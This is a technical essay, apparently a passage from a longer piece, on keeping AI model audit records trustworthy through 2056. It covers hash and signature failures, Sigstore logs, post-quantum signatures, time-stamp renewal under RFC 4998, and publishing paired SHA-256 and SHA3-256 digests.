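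The second claim depends on different mathematics. Most model signatures use ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves. The secret key is a very large number, and the signer calculates the public key, a point on the curve, from it. Anyone who could work backward from the point to the number could sign as the owner of the key. On the usual curve, P-256, the best published method for ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps, roughly as many as a generic search for a SHA-256 collision. A large quantum computer could quickly recover the secret key using Shor's algorithm, as Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* explains, but would gain little against SHA-256.

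### When only the signature scheme fails

If by 2040 someone can compute secret ECDSA keys from public ones, but SHA-256 is still sound, the digest in the auditor's 2026 report will still match only the file the auditor tested. An official who gets the report from a trusted source, such as a printed copy in a library, will not need the signature.

The official has a problem if the report exists only as a digital file that somebody supplied with the model. A forger could write another report dated 2026, put in the digest of a different model and sign it in the auditor's name. Both signatures would be valid, and each digest would match its own file, so the forger would not need a collision. The auditor could also disown a genuine report by claiming it was forged, and the signature could no longer prove otherwise.

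A broken signature scheme does more damage to old records than a broken hash function. Collision attacks on SHA-1 left an honest developer's old digests safe, because an outsider still needs a second preimage to match them. Old signatures have no similar protection, because a forger who has the secret key can make a signature in 2040 that looks the same as one made in 2026.

Sigstore's certificates give some protection, since each is valid just long enough to sign one model. The developer's program then deletes the secret key. That does not stop this kind of forger, who can compute the key again from the public key in the certificate. But the certificate was valid only for a few minutes in 2026, so the forger also needs false evidence that the new signature dates from those minutes. How much can be forged therefore depends on whose keys have fallen:

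| Keys the forger has computed | What the forger can produce | What could still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's long-term key, used without a log | A signature on any file, with any date written in it | Independent evidence of the date |
| Sigstore's certificate authority | A new record in any developer's name, with today's date | A log entry that the developer did not make |
| The certificate authority and the time-stamping service | A record with a false date | Its absence from the log of that year |
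| These two and the log | A complete backdated record | Signatures of outside witnesses, or old copies of the log |
| All of these and the witnesses | A backdated record with witness signatures | Old copies of the log |

The log is a hash tree like the ones developers use for chunks of weights. Its operator regularly signs the root, and the signed root is called a checkpoint. To prevent the operator from showing different versions of the log to different people, independent parties called witnesses check that the log has only grown since the last checkpoint and then add their own signatures. Transparency.dev points out that forged checkpoints would also discredit an honest log. If someone signed a root for a false set of entries, outsiders could not tell which checkpoint was real and would have to conclude that the operator had cheated.

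An old copy of a checkpoint remains useful even after its signature can no longer be trusted. If a library printed the log's root in 2026, the official can check whether the log contained the auditor's entry by hashing the entry with its neighbors in the tree and comparing the result with the printed root. This check depends only on SHA-256 and the library's copy.

In the first version of Sigstore's log, Rekor, the log itself signed the time of each entry. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the second version leaves this to a separate time-stamping service, so a forger has to attack two keys to backdate a record. Sigstore also plans to replace the log periodically and close the old one to new entries. It tells users to store the proof of a log entry next to the signed file, because the log no longer offers a simple way to look one up. The official in 2046 would need this proof and the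 public key of a log that may have been offline for almost twenty years.

Replacing a key does not help as long as software still trusts the old one. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, warns that if attackers can forge certificates under an old root key, they can fool every program that still accepts that key, even if the program also accepts the replacement. A web browser can drop the old key, but this is harder for someone who checks old records, because a program that rejects the 2026 keys will also reject every genuine record from 2026.

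For this reason, signatures on long-lived records need attention earlier than Sigstore once suggested. The official will check the auditor's signature in 2046, and a forger has until then to compute the key. In its plan for quantum-resistant signatures, Sigstore (2025) told ordinary internet users not to worry much, since an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later but cannot attack a signature that way. This is true of a signature on a login, which nobody will check again next year.

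### Why Sigstore used one algorithm

For years Sigstore hard-coded ECDSA on P-256 with SHA-256 in most of its system. Trail of Bits, a security company that has since worked on making the choice flexible, says this was deliberate. Systems that let people choose among algorithms have often been insecure because attackers could choose too.

The best-known example comes from JSON Web Tokens, small signed messages that websites use to recognize logged-in users. Each token includes the name of the algorithm that protects it, and "none" was a permitted name. Some programs accepted unsigned tokens marked "none" as valid, so anyone could forge one. In a related attack, the forger changed the label so that the server treated its own public key, which the forger also knew, as a shared secret.

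An auditor's report has to name its hash function, and the official should check that function against an independent list of functions that were sound on the date in question. The web token attacks show that the official should not accept a function just because the report names it.

Sigstore now works in a similar way. By January 2026, Trail of Bits and the Sigstore developers had created a central list of permitted combinations, each fixing both a signature algorithm and a hash function. For example, P-256 goes with SHA-256 and the larger curve P-384 with SHA-384, so nobody can combine P-384 with MD5. The person who runs a log or certificate authority sets which combinations it accepts, and the signed data cannot affect that choice. Trail of Bits demonstrated this with a private log that accepted only two stronger combinations and rejected an entry signed with P-256.

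Developers can choose a combination when they sign ordinary files with Cosign, Sigstore's general signing program. The choice applies only to the developer's own signature, because Sigstore's certificate authority and log sign with keys that the developer cannot choose. For models, a stronger combination also protects only the manifest, the list of files that the developer signs. If the manifest lists SHA-256 digests and the developer signs it with P-384 and SHA-384, the link to the weights is still only as strong as SHA-256.

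Trail of Bits estimates that people may use software signed today for 20 years, but that its signature could become untrustworthy within 10. It wrote trial implementations of two quantum-resistant signature schemes, LMS and ML-DSA, to show that the new design can support future algorithms.

### The size of quantum-resistant signatures

NIST published its standards for two general-purpose quantum-resistant signature schemes in August 2024. ML-DSA is based on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in a space with a great many dimensions. SLH-DSA is built from hash functions. Both need much more space than ECDSA:

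| Scheme | Public key in bytes | Signature in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 65 | 70 to 72 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA | 32 to 64 | 7,856 to 49,856 |

Sigstore added ML-DSA to its specifications first because its signatures are smaller than SLH-DSA's. Sigstore planned to let developers experiment with ML-DSA keys as soon as possible, but to wait for a well-tested version in the standard library of Go, the language much of Sigstore is written in, before using ML-DSA in its public service.

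*Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, Conner's 2026 talk from Red Hat, compares three ways to upgrade the service itself. The least disruptive is to sign log entries and checkpoints twice, once with ECDSA and once with ML-DSA. The second also puts both kinds of signature in every certificate. In the third, the certificate authority collects certificates in a hash tree and signs only the root, so up to 295 developers share one large signature.

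| Design | Log entry | Signature file | What a quantum forger could no longer forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore today | 1.7 kB | 6.5 kB | Nothing |
| Log signed twice | 6.4 kB | 16.9 kB | Log entries and checkpoints |
| Log and certificates signed twice | 19.3 kB | 43.6 kB | Log entries, checkpoints and certificates |
| Certificates in a shared tree, log signed twice | 0.5 kB per certificate in a full batch | 15.1 kB | Log entries, checkpoints and certificates |

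These sizes are trivial for someone signing a model, since the largest signature file in the table is about one 36-millionth the size of Kimi K3. They are a problem for log operators, who store entries for very many small software packages, and for programs written on the assumption that signatures would always be short. Conner found such assumptions in databases, message formats and web requests.

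In Conner's comparison, the signature on the file remains ECDSA in all three designs, unless the developer also switches to a new kind of key. If only the log is signed with both ECDSA and ML-DSA, a forger could still make a certificate in a developer's name, but the entry would be visible in the log. Conner calls this monitoring, as opposed to quantum-resistant signing. It would still give the auditor's record substantial protection, because a forger in 2046 who had computed all the ECDSA keys of 2026 would also need an ML-DSA signature to insert a false entry into the 2026 log.

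That protection fails if the checking program accepts the older signature alone, because a forger can then leave out the ML-DSA signature. Sigstore listed this problem, known as signature stripping, among its open questions in 2025. The time-stamping service used with the newer log would also need to be quantum-resistant, because it now supplies the dates.

Sigstore's newer log depends on a toolkit called Tessera, which can sign checkpoints with ML-DSA, according to Transparency.dev. Some logs built with Tessera already do this, and test versions of the witnesses also add ML-DSA signatures. Sigstore's maintainers are considering a larger redesign as well. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* describes a plan to build verification around the log, so that a user would need little more than one signed checkpoint to verify a file.

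### The first week of December 2026

Until that week, most organizations expected to have several years to make such changes. Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) reports that the October edition of NIST's transition schedule deprecates both elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA, the other widely used public-key scheme, at all approved key sizes after 2030.

On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography, after AI companies told the government about discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement with two other US agencies that day, the NSA said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". It did not name the affected algorithms. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto,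 2026) reported that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call for a faster move.

Experts immediately tried to work out what had been found. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the list of algorithms the NSA wanted operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The list left out RSA and P-384, which the NSA still accepted as stopgaps. Hurst was not convinced, because the NSA's older guidance had already required P-384 or RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, and the list would have looked much the same without any new attack. Hurst's objection is good, and the public documents do not settle the matter. Both recommend moving to the new standards quickly.

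On December 3, 2026, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authority keys that use ECDSA on P-256 from March 15, 2027. Visitors to a website whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives "increased urgency" as the reason and links to the NSA's guidance, but does not mention the discoveries. So Google's decision to stop trusting P-256 keys is not evidence of what the AI companies found.

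Chrome's rule covers website certificates and does not apply to model signatures. The OpenSSF software checks model signatures without a browser and accepts certificates from Sigstore's own authority, so a signature made with P-256 will still verify on March 16. A model-sharing site may have to replace its website certificate by then, but that will not affect the signatures on the models it hosts.

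The same day, NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed recent results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards. It also asked cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections in light of AI progress. The British authorities responded more calmly and, according to Hurst, referred organizations to their existing timetable, under which the most important work should be finished by January 1, 2031.

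On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics", so fixing a faulty program would not remove them. They did not name an algorithm. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

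They are also keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret, which they have good reasons to do, but this makes old records harder to judge. The official can compare the date of a SHA-1 digest with the published dates of the attacks, but has no such date for the affected signature scheme. The companies point out that the weaknesses had always been there, so someone else may have found them earlier and kept quiet, as the makers of Flame did with their attack on MD5. An auditor who signed a report in November 2026 cannot tell whether the signature's algorithm is among those affected. The sensible response is to get independent evidence of the report's date now, while nobody has reason to suspect a forgery.

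### What the announcements imply for SHA-256

Anthropic and OpenAI say that their findings do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. One of these, SLH-DSA, is built almost entirely from hash functions, and some of its versions use SHA-256. If the models had found a way to reverse SHA-256, those versions would have been weakened, and the companies could hardly have made this claim. This is only an inference, because the companies do not mention hash functions.

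How far the inference goes depends on which property of the hash function SLH-DSA needs. Its basic idea goes back to a scheme that Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s. To sign a single 256-bit digest, the signer does the following:

1. Pick 512 secret random strings and arrange them in 256 pairs, one pair for each bit.
2. Hash all the strings and publish the 512 results as the public key.
3. For each bit of the digest, reveal the first string of the pair if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1.

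Anyone can hash the revealed strings and compare the results with the public key. To sign a different digest, a forger needs at least one string that the signer has kept secret. Only its hash is public, so the forger has to find a preimage. Finding collisions would not help, because the honest signer picked all the strings. With 32-byte strings, the signature is 8,192 bytes. The signer can use the key safely only once, since a second signature would reveal more of the strings.

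SLH-DSA connects an enormous number of more compact schemes of the same kind through hash trees. The signer therefore has one short public key and does not have to track which parts are used up. The honest signer also builds the trees, so an attacker would need a second preimage to replace part of one. Before hashing the message, the signer mixes in a value that outsiders cannot predict, so a collision prepared in advance is useless, as in NIST's randomized hashing.

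SLH-DSA therefore does not rest mainly on collision resistance, which is the property an audit commitment needs most:

| Suppose someone could find, for SHA-256, | Effect on SLH-DSA with SHA-256 | Effect on an audit commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Preimages or second preimages | Very probably broken | Broken |
| Collisions only | Mostly unaffected | The developer could have one model audited and run another |

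If a laboratory discovered a practical collision attack on SHA-256, it could say with some justification that the main form of SLH-DSA was still secure. But the attack would weaken the variant in the second row, in which the signer first hashes the message without the random value. The companies' reassurance refers generally to "NIST's post-quantum standards", so it is unclear whether they had this variant in mind.

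ML-DSA gives somewhat better evidence, though about a different function. It reduces each message to a digest with SHAKE256, a close relative of SHA-3, and a forger who could find collisions in SHAKE256 could transfer a signature from one message to another. If ML-DSA is unaffected, such collisions are presumably still infeasible to find. This is not evidence about SHA-256, whose design is unrelated, but it is mildly encouraging for an auditor who also prints a SHA-3 digest.

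Companies' reactions also suggest that SHA-256 is not affected. Google's long-term replacement for today's web certificates, Merkle Tree Certificates, depends on hash trees, and Chrome is due to support it very early in 2027. The Hacker News reports that Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, moved its deadline for quantum-resistant systems forward from 2029 to 2027. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects remarks in which Cloudflare's chief executive said that the company had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem concerned "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". That advice is deliberately broad and does not identify an algorithm, but it does not include hash functions. If the people who knew the details doubted SHA-256, they would probably not be building more on hash trees.

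None of this tests SHA-256's collision resistance. The best evidence on that is still the published research on shortened versions of the function.

Even without the events of December, an auditor would have reason to prefer SLH-DSA, because it depends on a hash function, as the digest already does. An ECDSA or ML-DSA signature adds a new way for the record to fail, because a mathematical discovery could break the signature while the digest was still sound. Lattices also came under new scrutiny that week, when Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though the attack is theoretical and far from practical. ML-DSA makes sense for Sigstore because a busy log has to store many signatures, but an auditor who signs a few reports a year can easily store a 50-kilobyte SLH-DSA signature with each.

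A report signed with SLH-DSA still depends on the hash's collision resistance, because the report applies to every model with the digest it lists. Changing to SLH-DSA also does not protect reports that the auditor has already signed with ECDSA. Those need a newer signature or time stamp while the ECDSA signature is still good evidence.

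## Renewing a record before its hash function fails

A new time stamp can keep an old signature useful because it shows that the signature existed before anyone could forge it. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed this in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992) and pointed out that the same method can renew time stamps. An archive can keep moving a record to new hash functions for as long as someone maintains it, provided each move happens before the current function fails.

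### Why the chain holds

Suppose a record C contains the auditor's report, its signature, its time stamp and the SHA-256 digest of the weights W. While SHA-256 is still sound, the archive chooses a newer hash function N and does the following:

1. Check that W still matches the SHA-256 digest in C.
2. Hash the weights to get N(W) and the old record to get N(C).
3. Join the two digests, hash the result with N and have a time-stamping service stamp it.

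Years later SHA-256 has failed, and an official has to decide whether W is the model the auditor tested. The official can reason like this:

1. N is still sound, and W and C match the newer time stamp. Both therefore existed in exactly this form on the day of the renewal.
2. W matches the SHA-256 digest in C. Someone might be able to fake such a match today, but W already matched on the day of the renewal, when nobody could make a second file to fit a given digest.
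3. The old signature and time stamp also existed on that day, when nobody could forge them. The auditor therefore did sign the report in 2026.

The official relies on SHA-256 only up to the renewal. NIST follows similar logic when it lets agencies check old SHA-1 time stamps.

Renewing a record after its hash function fails proves much less. The new time stamp shows that the weights and the record existed and matched on the renewal date, but a forger could have made one to fit the other shortly before. As with old SHA-1 digests, independent proof of the digest's date can still make the record trustworthy, but only while finding second preimages remains infeasible.

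A renewal must stamp the document together with its old certificate. The certificate contains only the old digest, so stamping it alone leaves the old hash function as the only link to the document. Haber and Stornetta thought the certificate alone was enough when they first suggested renewal in 1991, and Bayer and colleagues later corrected this.

If the archive timestamps only the old record, a forger has until the day of the dispute to find a second preimage for the model's weights. Hashing the weights again with a new hash function at renewal shortens that deadline to the day of the renewal.

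Renewing a record cannot protect an audit against a collision that the developer prepared beforehand. Buldas and Laur (2006), in *Do Broken Hash Functions Affect the Security of Time-Stamping Schemes?*, consider an inventor who makes two files with the same digest, has one time-stamped and later presents the other. They do not count this as an attack on time-stamping, since both files existed on the stamped date. It would defeat an audit, however, because the auditor tested only one of the files. They also found that a single collision leaves most dates intact, although they advised against using MD5 to shorten documents before time-stamping.

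### The standard format

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, turned renewal into an internet standard, RFC 4998, for archives that may have to keep signed data for 30 years or more. An evidence record is a growing list of time stamps, and the archive can extend it in two ways:

| | Time stamp renewal | Hash renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The time stamp's signature algorithm is weakening, or its certificate is about to expire | The hash function used on the files is weakening |
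| What the archive hashes | The latest time stamp | Every file, and all earlier time stamps |
| Hash function for the files | The same as before | A new one |
| Does it need the weights? | No | Yes |
| Data to read for Kimi K3 | Some kilobytes | 1.56 terabytes |

In a hash renewal, the archive computes one value for each file d with the new function H:

H(H(d) | H(all earlier time stamps for d)).

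It puts these values in a hash tree and has a service time-stamp the root. Kimi K3 would need 118 values but only one new time stamp, and the same tree could cover any number of other models.

To check the record, the official works through the time stamps in order. Each must have been valid when the archive added the next, and the last must be valid on the day of the check. The archive therefore has to monitor only the algorithms used in its latest time stamp. It must also keep the old certificates, since nobody can check the earlier time stamps without them.

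The official also needs to know when each algorithm stopped being sound. An evidence record can list these dates, such as 2010 for SHA-1, but no time stamp protects the list, so the official has to confirm them elsewhere. The standard also leaves it to the archive or the owner to notice when an algorithm is weakening. For SHA-256, it would be sensible to renew the record once there is a theoretical collision attack on all 64 steps. The same rule would have given an archive 12 years to renew its SHA-1 records before the first collision.

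An archive may still find out too late that someone has secretly broken an algorithm. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least two evidence records for the same data, with different hash functions and with time-stamping services that use different signature algorithms.

Software exists for both operations, such as the free cryptographic library documented in Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*. But people seem to think less about the hash function than about keys. *Renewing cryptographic timestamps* notes that discussions of renewal are usually about a service's new signing keys.

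Renewal tools can disappear. In June 2017 Estonia updated its national ID card software to include TeRa, a program that found old signed documents on a user's computer and put new time stamps on them. According to *next version id card software will introduce several significant changes*, published by RIA, the state information system authority, RIA had planned to support TeRa for one year, extended support because of demand, and later removed the program when few people still used it. Anyone who had not renewed their documents by then had to find another tool.

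### Keeping the weights

Renewing a hash takes little computing. At the speeds Sigstore measured, hashing Kimi K3 again would take between four minutes and four hours. Keeping its 1.56 terabytes intact for decades is harder, because a single changed bit makes a weight file fail its check, and the archive can then no longer renew the record. For 1,000 models of this size, the archive would have to read 1.56 petabytes, which takes 18 days at one gigabyte a second, but it could renew all their time stamps with a single new one.

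If the developer has deleted the weights, as EU documentation rules allow, the archive can renew only the time stamp. A new time stamp keeps the date of the old digest secure but does not strengthen the digest's link to the weights. Deleting one file from an evidence record leaves the proofs for the other files intact.

A developer can renew the record of a secret model without showing anyone the weights, because it can compute the new digest itself. Nobody else can check at the time that it hashed the right file. But a developer gains little by submitting the digest of another model, since in a later dispute it must present one file that matches both the old and new digests. It would only make its own record useless, which it could also do by deleting the weights. A regulator worried about this needs someone independent to hold a copy of the weights.

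The independent party could hold an encrypted copy and renew its hash without being able to read it. Gondrom and colleagues describe two drawbacks. First, the evidence then covers the encrypted file, so the encryption method must prevent a dishonest owner from choosing a different key or algorithm that decrypts the file to something else. Second, the archive cannot switch to a better encryption method later, because the new file would no longer match the evidence. A developer who wants secrecy until 2056 would therefore depend on the encryption of 2026. Geihs (2018) adds in *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality* that secrecy cannot be renewed as integrity can, because nobody can make an adversary delete what it has already copied.

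Publishing only a hiding commitment avoids this risk. Geihs shows how to renew such a commitment by making a new one to both the weights and the old commitment. Halevi and Micali's scheme hides the weights even from someone with unlimited computing power, and it is suitable if the hash function meets a stronger condition than collision resistance.

### What the security proof assumes

The renewal method had no formal proof of security for about 25 years, partly because of a problem with timing. A typical proof shows that a successful forgery would yield a hash collision. But someone might present a forged record in 2056, long after SHA-256 has failed, and their success would not show that anyone could have broken SHA-256 while it was in use.

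Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann (2017), in *Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions*, solved this for time stamps that rely on hash functions and a public list of hash tree roots. They assume that the hash functions are "preimage aware", meaning that anyone who publishes a digest and can later show a matching file must have known that file when they published the digest. More precisely, a program with access to all the attacker's hash calculations could write down the file at that moment. In the proof, cheating can therefore be detected on the day of publication, without waiting for the forgery.

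The proof allows attackers to become more powerful every year and to switch to new kinds of machine, such as quantum computers. It depends on the following conditions:

- Each hash function is preimage aware for as long as the archive relies on it.
- The archive renews every record before the function fails.
- The public list shows each root with its true date, and nobody can alter it.
- The hash functions contain an idealized component, which real functions only approximate.

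Nobody can verify the first two conditions in advance. An archive that misjudges when SHA-256 will fail gets no protection from the proof.

Geihs calculates how the risk grows over time. After t years, the probability of a successful forgery is at most about

12 × t³ × (N × R)² × L × δ,

where N is the number of files under each root, R the number of roots published each year, L the number of new time-stamping schemes each year, and δ a measure of how likely an attacker is to break one hash function. With about four billion files under each root, one root a day, ten new schemes a year and δ = 2^-192, the limit is 2^-104 after one year and 2^-84 after 100 years. For 30 years, the formula gives 2^-89. With δ = 2^-128 it gives only about 2^-25, or one in 43 million. These are upper limits, and no known attack comes close to them. They suggest choosing hash functions with a wide margin, and keeping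 N small. Cutting N to 65,536 improves the limit by a factor of 2^32, far more than the factor of a million lost between year 1 and year 100.

For time stamps that rely on signatures, Geihs proves that the probability of a forgery is at most the sum of the probabilities that someone breaks each service's signatures during its period of use. The proof assumes that the services sign the correct time.

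### Publishing two digests from the start

An auditor who publishes two digests from unrelated hash functions has in effect renewed the record once in advance. The auditor can compute both in one pass through the file, and nobody has to keep the weights for a later renewal. If the developer will soon delete the model, the auditor will have no later chance to add another hash function.

If a record contains both the SHA-256 and SHA3-256 digests of a model, a dishonest developer who finds two models with the same SHA-256 digest still can't pass one off as the other, because their SHA3-256 digests will differ. The pair is therefore at least as hard to break as the stronger of the two functions.

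It is not much harder, though. The two digests have 512 bits in total, so one might expect a generic collision search to take 2^256 work. In 2004 Joux, in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions. Application to Cascaded Constructions*, showed that an attacker can do far better if at least one function carries a running value no longer than its digest, as SHA-256 does. For two digests of n bits each, the work is about

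n × 2^(n/2) + 2^(n/2).

For a pair of 256-bit hashes that includes SHA-256, finding a collision takes about 2^136 work, only 256 times the work for SHA-256 alone. Finding a preimage or second preimage for the pair takes about 2^256 work instead of 2^512. Joux advised treating such a pair as "essentially as secure as the best" of its two members, "no more". The low price Leurent and Peyrin gave for a collision in both MD5 and SHA-1 is consistent with Joux's result.

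Joux left open what happens when both functions are weak. Hoch and Shamir (2008), in *On the Strength of the Concatenated Hash Combiner*, proved that finding a collision in the pair still requires 2^(n/2) work, even if the attacker can easily find collisions in each function separately. For two 256-bit digests that is 2^128, far more than anyone can compute. They modeled the functions as random apart from the weakness, and real flaws may be easier to combine.

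In *New Attacks on the Concatenation and XOR Hash Combiners*, Dinur (2016) studied pairs of hash functions that both use the same kind of construction as SHA-256. SHA3-256 uses a different kind, which is another reason to prefer it as the partner for SHA-256.

The alternative is one longer digest:

| Published digests | Characters | Generic collision work | If someone finds a flaw common to SHA-2 |
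|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 64 | 2^128 | No protection left |
| SHA-384 | 96 | 2^192 | Probably none |
| SHA-512 | 128 | 2^256 | Probably none |
| SHA-256 and SHA3-256 | 128 | About 2^136 | SHA3-256 still holds |
| SHA-384 and SHA3-384 | 192 | At least 2^192 | SHA3-384 still holds |

SHA-512 resists a generic search much better than the pair of the same length. But a generic search for a SHA-256 collision is already infeasible, and the pair protects against design flaws, which broke MD5 and SHA-1 and are the more likely kind of failure. An auditor with room for 192 characters can have both advantages.

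A second digest also makes software more complicated, and it may add no security if other parts of the system still depend on one function. Donenfeld (2022) made this objection on the mailing list of Gentoo, a version of Linux whose package lists contain two digests for every file. He proposed keeping only SHA-512, partly because the signatures on these lists already depended on it. An audit report can have the same weakness if it lists two digests but its signature and time stamp cover a single hash of the report. A forger who could find second preimages for that hash function could write a different report, containing any digests they chose, that matched the old signature. The auditor should use a strong function for the signature and time stamp too, or get a second signature based on an unrelated function.

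### A record from 2026 to 2056

The following example combines these measures. All its events and dates are invented and are not forecasts.

In December 2026 an auditor tests a model and writes a report listing the SHA-256 and SHA3-256 digests of every model file. The auditor signs the report with ECDSA. A time-stamping service stamps the signed report, using a version of SLH-DSA that does not depend on SHA-256. The service's certificate runs until 2040. An independent archive keeps the weights, public keys and certificates. In 2035 it renews the record with a new hash function, N, and a time stamp whose certificate runs until 2060. In 2056 the developer's successor denies that the archived model is the one the auditor tested.

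| Year | Invented event | What the renewed record proves | What the record proves without the renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | The auditor signs, and the service stamps the report | The auditor approved this report in 2026, and the archived weights match it | The same |
| 2027 | ECDSA fails | The same, because the time stamp shows that the signature is older than the failure | The same |
| 2035 | The archive renews the hash | The same, with N as a further link to the weights | The same, with no new link |
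| 2040 | The first time stamp's certificate expires | The same, because the 2035 time stamp covers the first one | The weights match the report, but its date and author need outside evidence |
| 2045 | Researchers publish a practical collision attack on SHA-256 | The same, through N and SHA3-256 | The weights match the report through SHA3-256, but its date and author still need outside evidence |
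| 2056 | The dispute | The archived model is the one the auditor tested | The same, but only if outside evidence confirms the report |

Without the renewal, the expired certificate weakens the record more than the collision attack does. After 2040 the service may no longer protect its old key or announce a leak. A forger who obtained that key could backdate a false report signed with the auditor's broken ECDSA key. If a library had a printed copy of the genuine report, the official could ignore the signatures and rely on the SHA3-256 digest.

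In this example, renewing only the time stamp in 2035 would have been enough. It would have preserved the report's date and author, and SHA3-256 would have preserved the link to the weights. The archive could have done this without access to the weights, though someone would have to find a copy before the official could compare anything in 2056. Hashing the weights again with N becomes essential if SHA3-256 also fails and second preimages become feasible.

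If the auditor listed only the SHA-256 digest, the official can still prove the case through N if the record was renewed in 2035. Without that renewal, the SHA-256 digest is in much the same position as the laboratory's SHA-1 digest from 2010. The match is still good evidence if the library's copy confirms the date, but it proves little without any such confirmation.
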